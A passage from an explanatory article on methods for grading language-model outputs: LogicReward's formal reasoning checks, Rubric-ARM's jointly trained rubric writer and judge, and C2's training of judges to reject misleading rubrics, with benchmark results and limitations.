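The untrained model scored 60.4%. Without known answers, LogicReward's lead over using the model's own confidence shrinks from 7.1 points to 1.0, so the formal check may add little for problems with no answer key. In a manual review of 100 correct answers from a model trained with LogicReward, the reasoning was free of flaws in only 68%, though this was higher than the 57% for the original Qwen3-8B. The method is slower than checking final answers, which matters most when a model generates new answers throughout training.

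### Learning criteria from preferences

If experts can't write criteria that people apply consistently, recorded preferences may help find better ones. Rubric-ARM, a method by Xu, Liu and colleagues, trains a rubric writer and a judge by rewarding them for matching human preferences. It alternates between the two, training one while the other stays fixed.

In one test, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM wrote a rule that the answer must address thumb wars directly and chose the answer that did, while another judge model chose an answer about armed conflict. Across a set of benchmarks, Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8, compared with 70.1 for an earlier rubric-based model whose writer and judge were trained separately. On a creative writing benchmark, a subject not covered in its training, it scored 63.2 against 60.3. A model trained with Rubric-ARM as the reward averaged 55.4 on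 instruction following and general helpfulness, compared with 52.3 with a rival reward model and 46.8 before training.

A judge that follows every rubric it is given can do worse than one with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this on 300 difficult comparisons. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. Part of the gap between good and bad rubrics comes from how GPT-5 had rated them, since one criterion was how well a rubric distinguished the preferred answer from the other. But the result for bad rubrics still shows that written criteria can mislead a judge that would otherwise have chosen correctly.

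C2 trains the judge to reject misleading rubrics. For each comparison, a model generates 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how far each one moves the judge toward or away from the preferred answer. The most helpful and most misleading rubrics become training examples for both the rubric generator and the judge. When the trained judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it ignores the rubric and compares the answers directly.

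This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 55.0% to 58.3% for an older model, Tulu3-8B. Giving the original judges rubrics from a model four times as large raised accuracy to 78.4% and 70.4%, respectively. For Tulu3-8B, better rubrics improved accuracy far more than the ability to reject bad ones.

Both methods need thousands of comparisons, and both define a good rubric as one that reproduces people's choices. If people preferred longer answers, a rubric that rewards length would count as good. To learn criteria for validity, a developer could instead train on pairs of proofs that specialists have checked, one valid and one invalid. The rubric writer would then be rewarded for criteria that expose the error, even if most readers would have missed it.
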